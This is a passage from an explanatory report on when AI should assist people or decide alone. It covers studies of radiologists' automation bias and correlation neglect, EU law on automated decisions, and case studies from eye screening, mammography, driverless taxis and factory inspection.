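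Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

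Participants' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when those predictions were on the screen. The predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

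final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combined the AI's evidence with her own judgement perfectly would give each a weight of 1, after removing from the AI's evidence whatever her judgement already included. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI's evidence a larger weight (*b*) than one's own judgement (*d*), and automation neglect as giving it a smaller one. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists as a group showed automation neglect, giving the AI too little weight.

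But giving the AI's advice too little weight can't explain the harm. A radiologist who made only that mistake would move her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, so whenever the advice changed her decision, the change would be an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove this mathematically and conclude that the radiologists must have made a second mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

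The second mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much independence matters with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one flag is known, the probability of disease is 6.5%, because healthy people are far more common. If both raise a flag and their judgements are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

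Suppose the doctor and the AI always flag the same patients, because both react to the same shadows on the X-rays. The second flag adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1%.

Correlation neglect can lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she raises her own, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI has analysed the same shadow. If it normally gives a much higher figure for shadows like this one, 30% is a reason for her to lower her estimate.

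The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimates, although correctly combining it with their own assessments would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of the assessments, someone who neglected the overlap would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. In those cases, the AI's advice increased the radiologists' error by about 0.04, compared with an average error of 0.22.

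These results come from an image model trained before 2020, and the "correct" answers are expert opinions, although the findings held under several other ways of defining them. The radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or longer experience would help the rest. A more accurate AI won't necessarily help them on its own if it analyses the same X-ray, because it still shares its evidence with the radiologist.

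### When the model favours AI alone

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of when this mistake makes it better to let the AI decide alone. In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues in a common pool and average them to estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also sees.

The model measures information as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H that of the person's clues, and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

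- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part of the last formula is the error the person would make if the two sets of clues really were independent. The second part is the extra error caused by their overlap.

For example, suppose the person has 100 clues, the AI has 200, and they share 90, so λ is 0.45. If 100 clues together have a precision of 1, and so does the starting knowledge, the expected error is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.363 for the person with AI and 0.333 for the AI alone. The person with AI therefore has a much lower error than the person alone, but a higher one than the AI alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected show the same pattern.

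Setting the last two formulas equal gives the precision above which the AI alone does better than the person with AI:

τ_A = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, so that the AI's information is a multiple of the person's, the formulas give these ranges:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
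| 25% | Never | Up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 67% | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap between what the person and the AI know is small, the AI should decide alone only if it is far better informed than the person. At an overlap of 67%, a weak AI does harm as an assistant, because it mostly repeats what the person already knows and she counts that information twice. With these values, the two should never work together once the overlap exceeds 75%.

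The results depend on the strong assumptions that all errors follow a normal distribution and that harm grows with the square of the error. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are, so her only mistake is to ignore the overlap, which she never learns to correct. It leaves out the cost of her time. It also leaves out that the real radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so the table should not be used to set a threshold for a hospital.

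In this model, AI alone would never be best if the person combined the clues correctly. Amin and colleagues therefore see training and better interfaces as ways to keep people useful for longer. But the person can add very little. In the example with 100 and 200 clues, a person who made perfect use of both estimates would have an expected error of 0.331, against 0.333 for the AI alone. The difference is small because the AI already has 90 of the person's 100 clues, and no employer would pay much for it.

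Amin and colleagues also conclude that automation becomes inevitable as AI improves, if people keep using it as badly as they do now. This follows only if the AI can keep gathering information. In their model, the AI can't get some information, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. If the information it can get never brings it up to the threshold, a person with AI will still decide better than the AI alone, however good the software becomes.

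The model's most useful lesson is to give the reviewer information that the AI doesn't have. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiologist experiment, says in the Wharton discussion that a slightly weaker AI can likewise make a better partner if it uses information the person doesn't have. An inspector on a factory line who judges a needle from the camera's picture mostly repeats the camera's work, but if she can turn the needle under a lamp or feel it for a burr, she has evidence that the camera lacks.

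### Help where the AI was already right

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether AI assistance helps people where it matters most, on questions that the AI gets wrong. The 1,886 questions ranged from science and long texts to conversations in which participants had to detect deception. More than 420 people recruited online took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

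Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But the improvement came mostly from people copying the AI's correct answers. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

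A second method divided each question into smaller ones and gave people only those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on some questions about long texts but didn't help with detecting deception. The AI's smaller questions covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but not whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

### Dividing the cases

If people and AI combine their judgements badly, an organisation can divide the cases between them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one lung condition. They used the AI's prediction for each patient to assign the case to the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than about $100, the AI decided almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists took part in 51%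 of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. It was rarely best for a radiologist to decide with AI.

A person and an AI can divide decisions through deferral, in which the AI passes a case to the person when it is not confident enough to decide. Deferral improves accuracy only if the person does better than the AI on those cases, which Xu and colleagues found can be hard to arrange. Excluding one question type that was too easy for the AI, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of participants 49.9%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division would have reached nearly 78%. The best division based on stated confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

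One reason was that the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Another reason was that questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On the questions where the AI was least confident, participants without help still did worse than it did, so handing those questions to them would have lowered accuracy.

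The participants weren't experts, and specialists might well have done better on the science questions. A plant's inspectors are specialists, but they may still do no better than the camera on the bottles it classifies with low confidence. Before setting up deferral, the plant should have them judge a sample of those bottles without seeing the camera's score, and then check their answers and the camera's against a careful examination of the glass.

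## What makes a setting controlled, and where AI decides alone today

A check of this kind measures how well the camera performs with the plant's own bottles and lighting, but not how long a new fault could go unnoticed or what a missed crack would do to a customer. So even if two plants run the same camera with the same error rate, it might be right for only one to leave it unattended.

### Five conditions

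A setting is controlled enough for AI to decide alone if it meets five conditions:

1. The inputs are limited and known.
2. The possible outcomes are few, and people judge them by an agreed standard.
3. People can measure errors soon after they happen.
4. The harm from an error is contained or reversible.
5. A safe fallback exists that needs no quick human rescue.

Inputs are limited when something keeps unfamiliar cases away from the machine, and known when its makers have tested it on the remaining cases. In Vision Systems Design's *Did We Celebrate Autonomous Quality Inspection Too Soon?* (2023), Zohar Kantor, who sells inspection software, compares a vehicle that moves material slowly around a quarry with a car in city traffic. Both may drive themselves, but the quarry's operator controls what the vehicle can encounter. Kantor sees a similar range in inspection. A simple check on a uniform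 product might need only about 50 pictures of good items, while a system that has to find subtle defects and ignore permitted ones needs a huge set of labelled pictures.

An agreed standard lets two people judge a decision the same way. They can check whether a bottle is cracked, and a laboratory can test the doubtful ones. It is harder to judge whether a bank should have refused a particular applicant, because the bank, the applicant and a regulator may each use a different standard, and no laboratory test can show which one to use.

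How quickly a fault must be found depends on how many decisions the machine makes in the meantime. Suppose a line handles 36,000 bottles an hour, one in 1,000 is cracked, and a smeared lens makes the camera miss every crack. An hourly check with test bottles would limit the number of cracked bottles that get through to about 36. With a weekly check and 100 hours of production a week, the number could reach 3,600.

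Harm is reversible when someone can undo it. For example, a plant can melt down a wrongly rejected bottle and make a new one. A cut hand is not reversible, but the plant can contain the risk by holding each batch in the warehouse until the camera's next test. If the camera has missed defective bottles, the plant loses the batch but nobody is hurt.

Engineers of driverless cars have worked hardest on the fallback condition. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, separates cars that need a driver ready to take over (level 3) from cars that reach a "minimal risk condition" by themselves, for example by stopping at the roadside (level 4). The distinction matters because, as Bainbridge found long ago, people who have only been watching are bad at taking over. A fallback also requires the machine to detect that it can no longer operate safely, which is difficult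 when its confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Most of what these conditions demand has to come from the surroundings:

| Condition | What the machine has to provide | What the surroundings have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, known inputs | Good results on the inputs it will meet | Barriers, fixed lighting, rules about what may enter |
| Few outcomes, agreed standard | Nothing | A written standard that people apply alike |
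| Errors measured soon | Records of each decision | Regular checks against the truth |
| Contained or reversible harm | Nothing | Storage, spare time, distance from people |
| Safe fallback | A signal that it can't cope | A state in which waiting does no harm |

A better model can handle a wider range of inputs and may detect more of the cases it can't handle, but it can't supply a standard for judging its decisions or make an injury reversible. An industrial plant can often make its setting more controlled without changing the model, by putting a hood over the camera or checking it more often.

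The list omits accuracy because the accuracy a plant needs depends on the harm an error could cause. The conditions determine whether a measured error rate will still hold next month and whether the organisation can tolerate the remaining errors. They are matters of degree, so an organisation that falls short on one needs to meet the others more fully.

### Whether the law allows it

The law may forbid full automation in a setting that meets all five conditions, or permit it in one that meets few of them. The main rule in the European Union is Article 22 of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

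An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still state their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, normally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

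The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. As National Law Review reports, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, since any harm came from the lender's independent choice. The court rejected this, ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

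The ruling depends on how closely banks follow the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, notes that the judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but only advice at another whose loan officers often depart from it. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, and SCHUFA would have owed the applicant none if the bank alone had counted as making the decision.

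Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the ruling also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so a company breaks it even if the person affected never complains.

The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under its version, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" on any of the same three grounds. The Commission also added that automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A bank employee can always assess a loan by hand, so a strict reading of "necessary" rules out most automated lending, while the Commission's reading would allow much of it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced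 to a formality.

National governments have partly reversed the changes to the text. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), returns to the "right not to be subject" wording. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticised the same reversal in an earlier draft because it preserves the SCHUFA prohibition and leaves the point about "necessary" only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges without binding them. The recital in the June draft adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

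EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had no position by 25 October and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Talks can't start until Parliament has a position, so companies still have to follow the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

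Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires a person on the loop who can intervene effectively. If a bank's clerk signs every credit refusal without reading it, the bank could satisfy that reading of Article 22 and still fail to meet Article 14.

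Article 14 isn't yet binding on most of these systems. Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and unprepared national authorities. The governments were due to approve the AI part on 29 June, according to the June draft on data law.

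### A refused loan and a rejected bottle

A credit model that refuses a loan and a sorter that rejects a bottle both compare a score with a limit, but Article 22 applies only to the loan decision because it concerns a person.

The loan also does badly on the five conditions. The bank can measure the errors it makes by lending but not by refusing, and a refused applicant may permanently lose a flat or a business. The bank does have a decent fallback, since an application can usually wait a day for a loan officer. The bank can also limit the inputs by accepting only certain kinds of application. This is a case for automating the approvals the bank is sure of and sending the rest to people. Approvals can also do harm if the borrower can't afford the debt, but the bank finds out when that happens.

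The sorter can come under Article 22 without any change to the machine. Suppose the plant links each reject to the employee who was running the filling machine at the time, and a program cuts the bonus of anyone whose reject rate passes 3%. The sorter still only rejects bottles, but the program makes decisions about workers, who could lose money because of a bad batch of glass.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

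Medicine has one well-established example of a machine that gives a result from an image without a clinician reading it. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and this can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for this damage in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices.

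The system can only refer the patient to an eye specialist, if it finds more than mild disease, or recommend another test in 12 months. The FDA also limited the inputs. It authorised the system for adults aged 22 and over with diabetes, photographed with a specified camera, and excluded several groups, such as people who had already had laser treatment and pregnant women, in whom the disease can advance very fast.

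*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten sites. Its results were compared with those of a specialist reading centre that had more and better images. The system detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, beating the goals of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

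At these rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the system catches 87 of them and misses 13, who are told to come back in a year. It also refers about 84 healthy people to a specialist. An unnecessary visit is easy to correct. A missed case is more serious, although the disease usually develops slowly and the next test gives a second chance to find it. Missed cases are therefore contained only if the clinic keeps track of its patients and they come back for that test.

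If a picture is too poor to read, the system gives no diagnosis and the staff take another. If that fails too, they refer the patient to a specialist, which is where the patient would have gone without the system. This fallback doesn't require anyone to step in within seconds. About 96% of the trial's participants got a result.

How often a system refuses an image depends on the building as much as on the software. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed a different system, from Google, in clinics in Thailand. The system refused 21% of the first 1,838 images, partly because nurses had to take them in rooms that weren't dark. Refusing was a safe fallback, but it was a burden on patients who then had to travel to a distant hospital.

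The main weakness is that errors are hard to measure once the system is in use. A clinic hears from the specialist about healthy patients it referred, but it may not learn for a year or more about the ones it wrongly cleared. Unless experts review a sample of the cleared pictures, the clinic can only guess at the error rate from the trial.

There is still a strong argument for using the AI, because the alternative is often no examination. Even if the AI misses one case in eight, it finds far more disease than a more accurate test that most patients skip. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination during their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination,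 compared with 22% of those referred.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, in European screening programmes. The Swedish MASAI trial let AI decide whether a second radiologist was needed. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score and the places the software had marked.

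The software allocates the readers by itself, but radiologists still decide whether to call a woman back for more tests. If the software wrongly gives a low score, the woman gets one human reading instead of two, which is a much smaller harm than getting none.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, report results for nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group with ordinary double reading (5.0 per 1,000). They made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692. The share of women called back without having cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

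Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the programme missed fewer dangerous ones, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. The researchers needed two more years to collect this data. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a rise of more than 18%, which met the target the researchers had set in advance.

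A two-year wait is too long to count as "soon", because a hospital that installed a faulty update could screen tens of thousands of women before interval cancers exposed the fault. The MASAI trial compensates for this by having a radiologist read every examination. Removing the radiologist from low-risk examinations would save much more work, but it would also remove the safeguard that made the slow measurement tolerable. MASAI provides no evidence on that step, because its radiologists read every examination and saw the AI's score as they read.

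### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis meet fewer of the conditions than either medical system but have the most impressive record. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

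Waymo did the analysis itself, but the gap is large and the distance is long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The distance is still too short to compare deaths reliably, because at the US average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three.

Waymo limits the inputs by choosing which cities and roads its cars use. The car industry calls this set of conditions the operational design domain. Waymo has far less control than a factory does, because it can't decide what a cyclist will do. Errors come to light quickly, since a crash is hard to overlook and the cars record their surroundings. But harm is neither contained nor reversible, and it can fall on people who never chose to ride in a driverless car.

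A setting with fewer kinds of input isn't always more controlled. Freeways don't have the pedestrians and crossings of city streets, but a self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop, and a stationary car on a freeway is itself a danger.

In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Its city service continued, which was sensible because the problem lay in one part of the domain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported two recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

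The cars can have an excellent average over 270 million miles and still fail at a freeway closure, because they seldom meet one and what they do there barely affects the average. The average also doesn't show the risk that comes from every car running much the same software, which is that a whole fleet can make the same mistake on the same night. When one human driver misreads a barrier, the next will probably read it correctly.

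Systems that share software can also overload their human fallback, because they may all request help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. Waiting for a person is a safe fallback for one car, but when hundreds wait at the same moment, they need people to rescue them quickly.

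Nobody fully controls the setting in which driverless taxis operate, but strong evidence partly makes up for that. The argument for allowing them is that human drivers injure more people in the same setting. This argument is good on the streets where Waymo collected the evidence, but weaker on roads where it has driven less.

### Why the worst performance matters

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is a remarkable result for a general-purpose robot. A factory is one of the most controlled workplaces, but whether the robot could work there unattended depends on what happens in the 4% of attempts that fail.

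Robots that succeed on 96% of parts can differ in how well they recover from failures. If such a robot packs kits of ten parts and its failures are independent, it completes only about 66% of kits without a failure. If it notices each failure and tries again, and the second attempt succeeds as often as the first, its success rate per part rises to 99.84%, which might be good enough. But if it fails because it can't grip a part in a shiny plastic bag, trying again won't help. A failure it doesn't notice is worse still, because a kit with the wrong bolt moves on to assembly.

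In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for AI models that answer questions about text and pictures. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one could also solve the other three, and do so every time.

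The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several chances, they got at least one right answer in every family of question variants. They got every answer right, across repeated runs and variants, in an average of 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one right answer and the share with all answers right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

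Part of the fall is arithmetic. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time. The fall still matters to someone who needs all four answers to be right. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary work.

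Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. These results are a reason for caution about replacing a purpose-built inspection camera with a general model, but they aren't evidence against the camera, which does one narrow task and needs its own tests.

A model's best performance matters when a person chooses among its results. A designer who asks for four drafts can pick the good one, so a model that succeeds once in four tries is useful to her. In an unattended process, the first answer takes effect, so the organisation gets bad answers as often as the model produces them.

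An average can also hide a condition in which the machine performs badly. Imagine a sorter that misses 0.1% of cracked clear bottles and 20% of cracked green ones. If 1% of cracked bottles are green, it misses an excellent 0.3% or so overall. But while the plant fills a large order in green glass, it misses 20%. An inspector at the belt might notice cracked bottles getting through, but with nobody there, the fault lasts until the next check.

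Before leaving a machine to decide alone, people should know how well it performs over repeated trials in the worst conditions it will meet. Every machine fails on some inputs, and limits on what it receives determine which of those failures matter. A plant that sorts only clear glass can ignore how its sorter performs on green glass, provided that something keeps green bottles off the belt.

### The same sorter at an airport

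Suppose an airport buys the sorter from the bottling plant, replaces the camera with an X-ray scanner, and trains the model to find weapons in bags. If the error rates stay the same, the machine catches 99% of bags with weapons and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Of 100,000 bottles in the plant, perhaps 100 are cracked. The sorter removes 99 of them, but it also throws out 999 good bottles, which the plant melts down. The airport may go many years without a bomb in any bag, yet its machine still flags 1,000 of every 100,000 bags. The airport can't discard those bags, so a person has to open each one, and almost every search finds nothing.

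The plant can measure how many defective bottles it misses by examining a sample of the bottles it accepted. An airport doesn't find out that it let a weapon through if the passenger lands without using it. The airport should send its own staff through with dummy weapons, but this only measures how well the machine finds the weapons that the staff thought of. Missing a real weapon could lead to hundreds of deaths.

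The fallback still works fairly well here. If the scanner stops, the bags stop, and passengers wait while people search the bags by hand. The delay is expensive, but a bag on a stationary belt is no more dangerous than before. The legal question is harder, because the airport is now making decisions about people. Opening a bag is a small intrusion, but a program that kept the bag's owner off the flight without a human decision could well fall under Article 22.

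The inputs differ most, because a weapon, unlike a crack in glass, may be deliberately disguised. A smuggler can send harmless objects of different shapes through the scanner to see which ones it flags. Once he finds a disguise that works, he can reuse it, and the 99% measured on ordinary weapons no longer applies to him. The airport could reasonably let the machine decide by itself which bags a person should open. Whether it could also let the machine clear the other bags alone would depend on how well the machine detects weapons disguised to get past it.

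## How factories sort rejected products automatically

Sorting rejects automatically can mean automating the decision to take an item off the line, or automating the later decision to scrap, rework or release it, which is called its disposition. Many factories automate the first decision and leave disposition to a person, much as a baggage scanner picks out suspicious bags and a person decides what happens to each one.

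The machine has to remove rejected items at the speed of the belt, but deciding what to do with them can usually wait because they are sitting in a bin. A plant can avoid that decision by scrapping everything the machine removes, which is cheap for bottles but expensive for vials of medicine.

Gassenbauer (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, describes two ways to inspect injectable drugs. In single-stage inspection, the machine's rejection is final. In two-stage inspection, doubtful units go through a "grey channel" to a more thorough inspection, such as a manual one, and can still pass. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, says manufacturers may consider two stages when a known cause, such as air bubbles, leads to many false rejects.

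A confirming inspection saves good vials, but it also gives defective ones another chance to get through. Suppose the machine and the confirming inspection each miss a certain defect 20% of the time. The machine passes 20% of the vials with that defect, and the confirming inspection passes a fifth of the 80% that the machine rejected, so 36% get through in all. The confirming inspection therefore has to be clearly better than the machine at recognising real defects.

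Staff need to know what is wrong with an item to rework it, and rework costs less if they find out early. In *Automating quality control through an expert system*, Scarton, Formentini and Romano (2025) worked with a small company in northern Italy on a line that assembles robot gearboxes. Presses push the parts together while sensors record position and force. The researchers built an expert system, a program that combines specialists' knowledge with past production data. It checks the sensor records after each step and can identify the faulty component. Defect identification rose from 6% with a test at the end of the line to 15% with checks at each step. The increase is useful only if the extra alarms are correct, but an early alarm lets staff replace a part before the line has built others around it.

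### From the lamp to the reject bin

Much of Bosch's inspection system for fuel injector needles is mechanical. A motor turns each needle under a lamp, 20 degrees at a time. A programmable logic controller, the rugged computer that runs factory machinery, synchronizes the motor with the cameras. According to Krishnaraj and Chopade, turning and photographing take about 55% of the time spent on each needle. The whole cycle is 27% shorter than manual inspection was.

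The system has to turn each needle because some defects in polished metal are invisible from some angles. In single test pictures, the model that checks the needle's sealing end found only 37% of the defects that people had marked. The complete system could still catch all 104 defective needles because it needs to find a defect in only one picture. If a defect were visible from ten angles and the model had an independent 37% chance of finding it from each, it would find the defect at least once 99% of the time. Real misses aren't fully independent, since a model that has hardly ever seen a type of defect may miss it from every angle.

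The fixed rules that use the marks to accept or reject a needle also depend on the camera setup. Bosch's quality standards give the permitted size of a blemish in millimetres, but the software measures pixels. The engineers photographed a target of known size to convert between the two. If someone later moves the camera closer, every blemish covers more pixels and the rules reject needles that meet the standard.

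When a model gives each product a score, engineers need pictures of known good and bad items to set the threshold for rejection. Ferrari and colleagues, working with medicine vials, set the threshold using different samples from those in the final test. Using the same samples for both would have fitted the threshold to those particular vials and made the system look better than it was.

The controller then has to remove the right item. The chocolate-bar sorter does this by counting belt movements. An apple sorter described in *Multimodal AI for Real‐Time Food Safety and Quality* instead labels each picture with the apple's number, which also gives the plant a record of what happened to each apple.

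*Evaluating SegFormer and U-Net for Real-Time Sensor-Based Sorting* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for crowded belts that doesn't track separate objects. On a laboratory machine that closely resembles industrial ones, the model labels every pixel as wood, other material or background. The software uses these labels directly to open the valves of 128 air nozzles. The belt moves at 2.9 metres a second and the nozzles are 120 mm from the camera's line of view, so the system has about 40 milliseconds to respond. Because the software doesn't process objects one by one, a crowded belt takes no longer to analyse than an empty one.

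Classifying waste correctly doesn't guarantee that it will be sorted cleanly. In recorded pictures of shredded furniture and other bulky waste, the better of the two main models reached a purity of about 99%, the share of pieces it would have kept that belonged there. When the machine physically sorted the waste, purity was 95.9%, but this was measured by weight instead of by number of pieces, so a few heavy pieces in the wrong stream could explain part of the gap. The same type of model reached 100% purity by weight when sorting peanut shells out of hibiscus tea.

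Heavy items are harder to blow off course. *Next-Generation Harvester Technologies* explains that an air jet works well on grain but often can't deliver enough force in a few milliseconds to divert a ripe tomato. A mechanical finger can knock the tomato away instead.

A plant can put a light sensor in the reject chute to confirm that a rejected item has left the line. If the controller fires the ejector and the sensor detects nothing, the controller can stop the belt. Without this check, the plant has a record of the machine's decision to reject the item but no record that the item left the line.

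Good records also help people review the decisions. Bosch's system stores the type of defect and the number of a picture that shows it, and the vial system displays a heat map of the most unusual areas. Some older machines don't keep their pictures permanently, which makes it hard to find out later why they rejected so many good items.

### Why bubbles look like particles

Older inspection software applies rules written by engineers. In Packaging Connections' *Amgen Invests in AI-Assisted Packaging Inspection*, an engineer at the machine maker Syntegon describes these as "pre-determined operations on specific areas" of the picture. One rule might be to reject any vial that contains a moving spot larger than a tenth of a millimetre.

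Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) tested a similar machine in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*. It spins the vial, takes 40 pictures and looks for objects that move against a fixed background. Movement distinguishes a particle in the liquid from a mark on the glass, but bubbles move too. The researchers looked at the pictures and found that the supposed defects were concentrated at the surface of the liquid, where the machine may have mistaken air bubbles for particles.

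Glare causes a similar problem, because a reflection and a crack can both appear as a thin bright line. An engineer can add a rule to tell them apart, since a crack turns with the vial while the reflection of a lamp stays roughly where it is. Movement can also help separate bubbles from particles, because a free bubble rises and many particles sink. But a bubble stuck to a syringe's rubber stopper doesn't rise, so the engineer has to add an exception for it, and each exception for bubbles may also let through a particle that looks like one.

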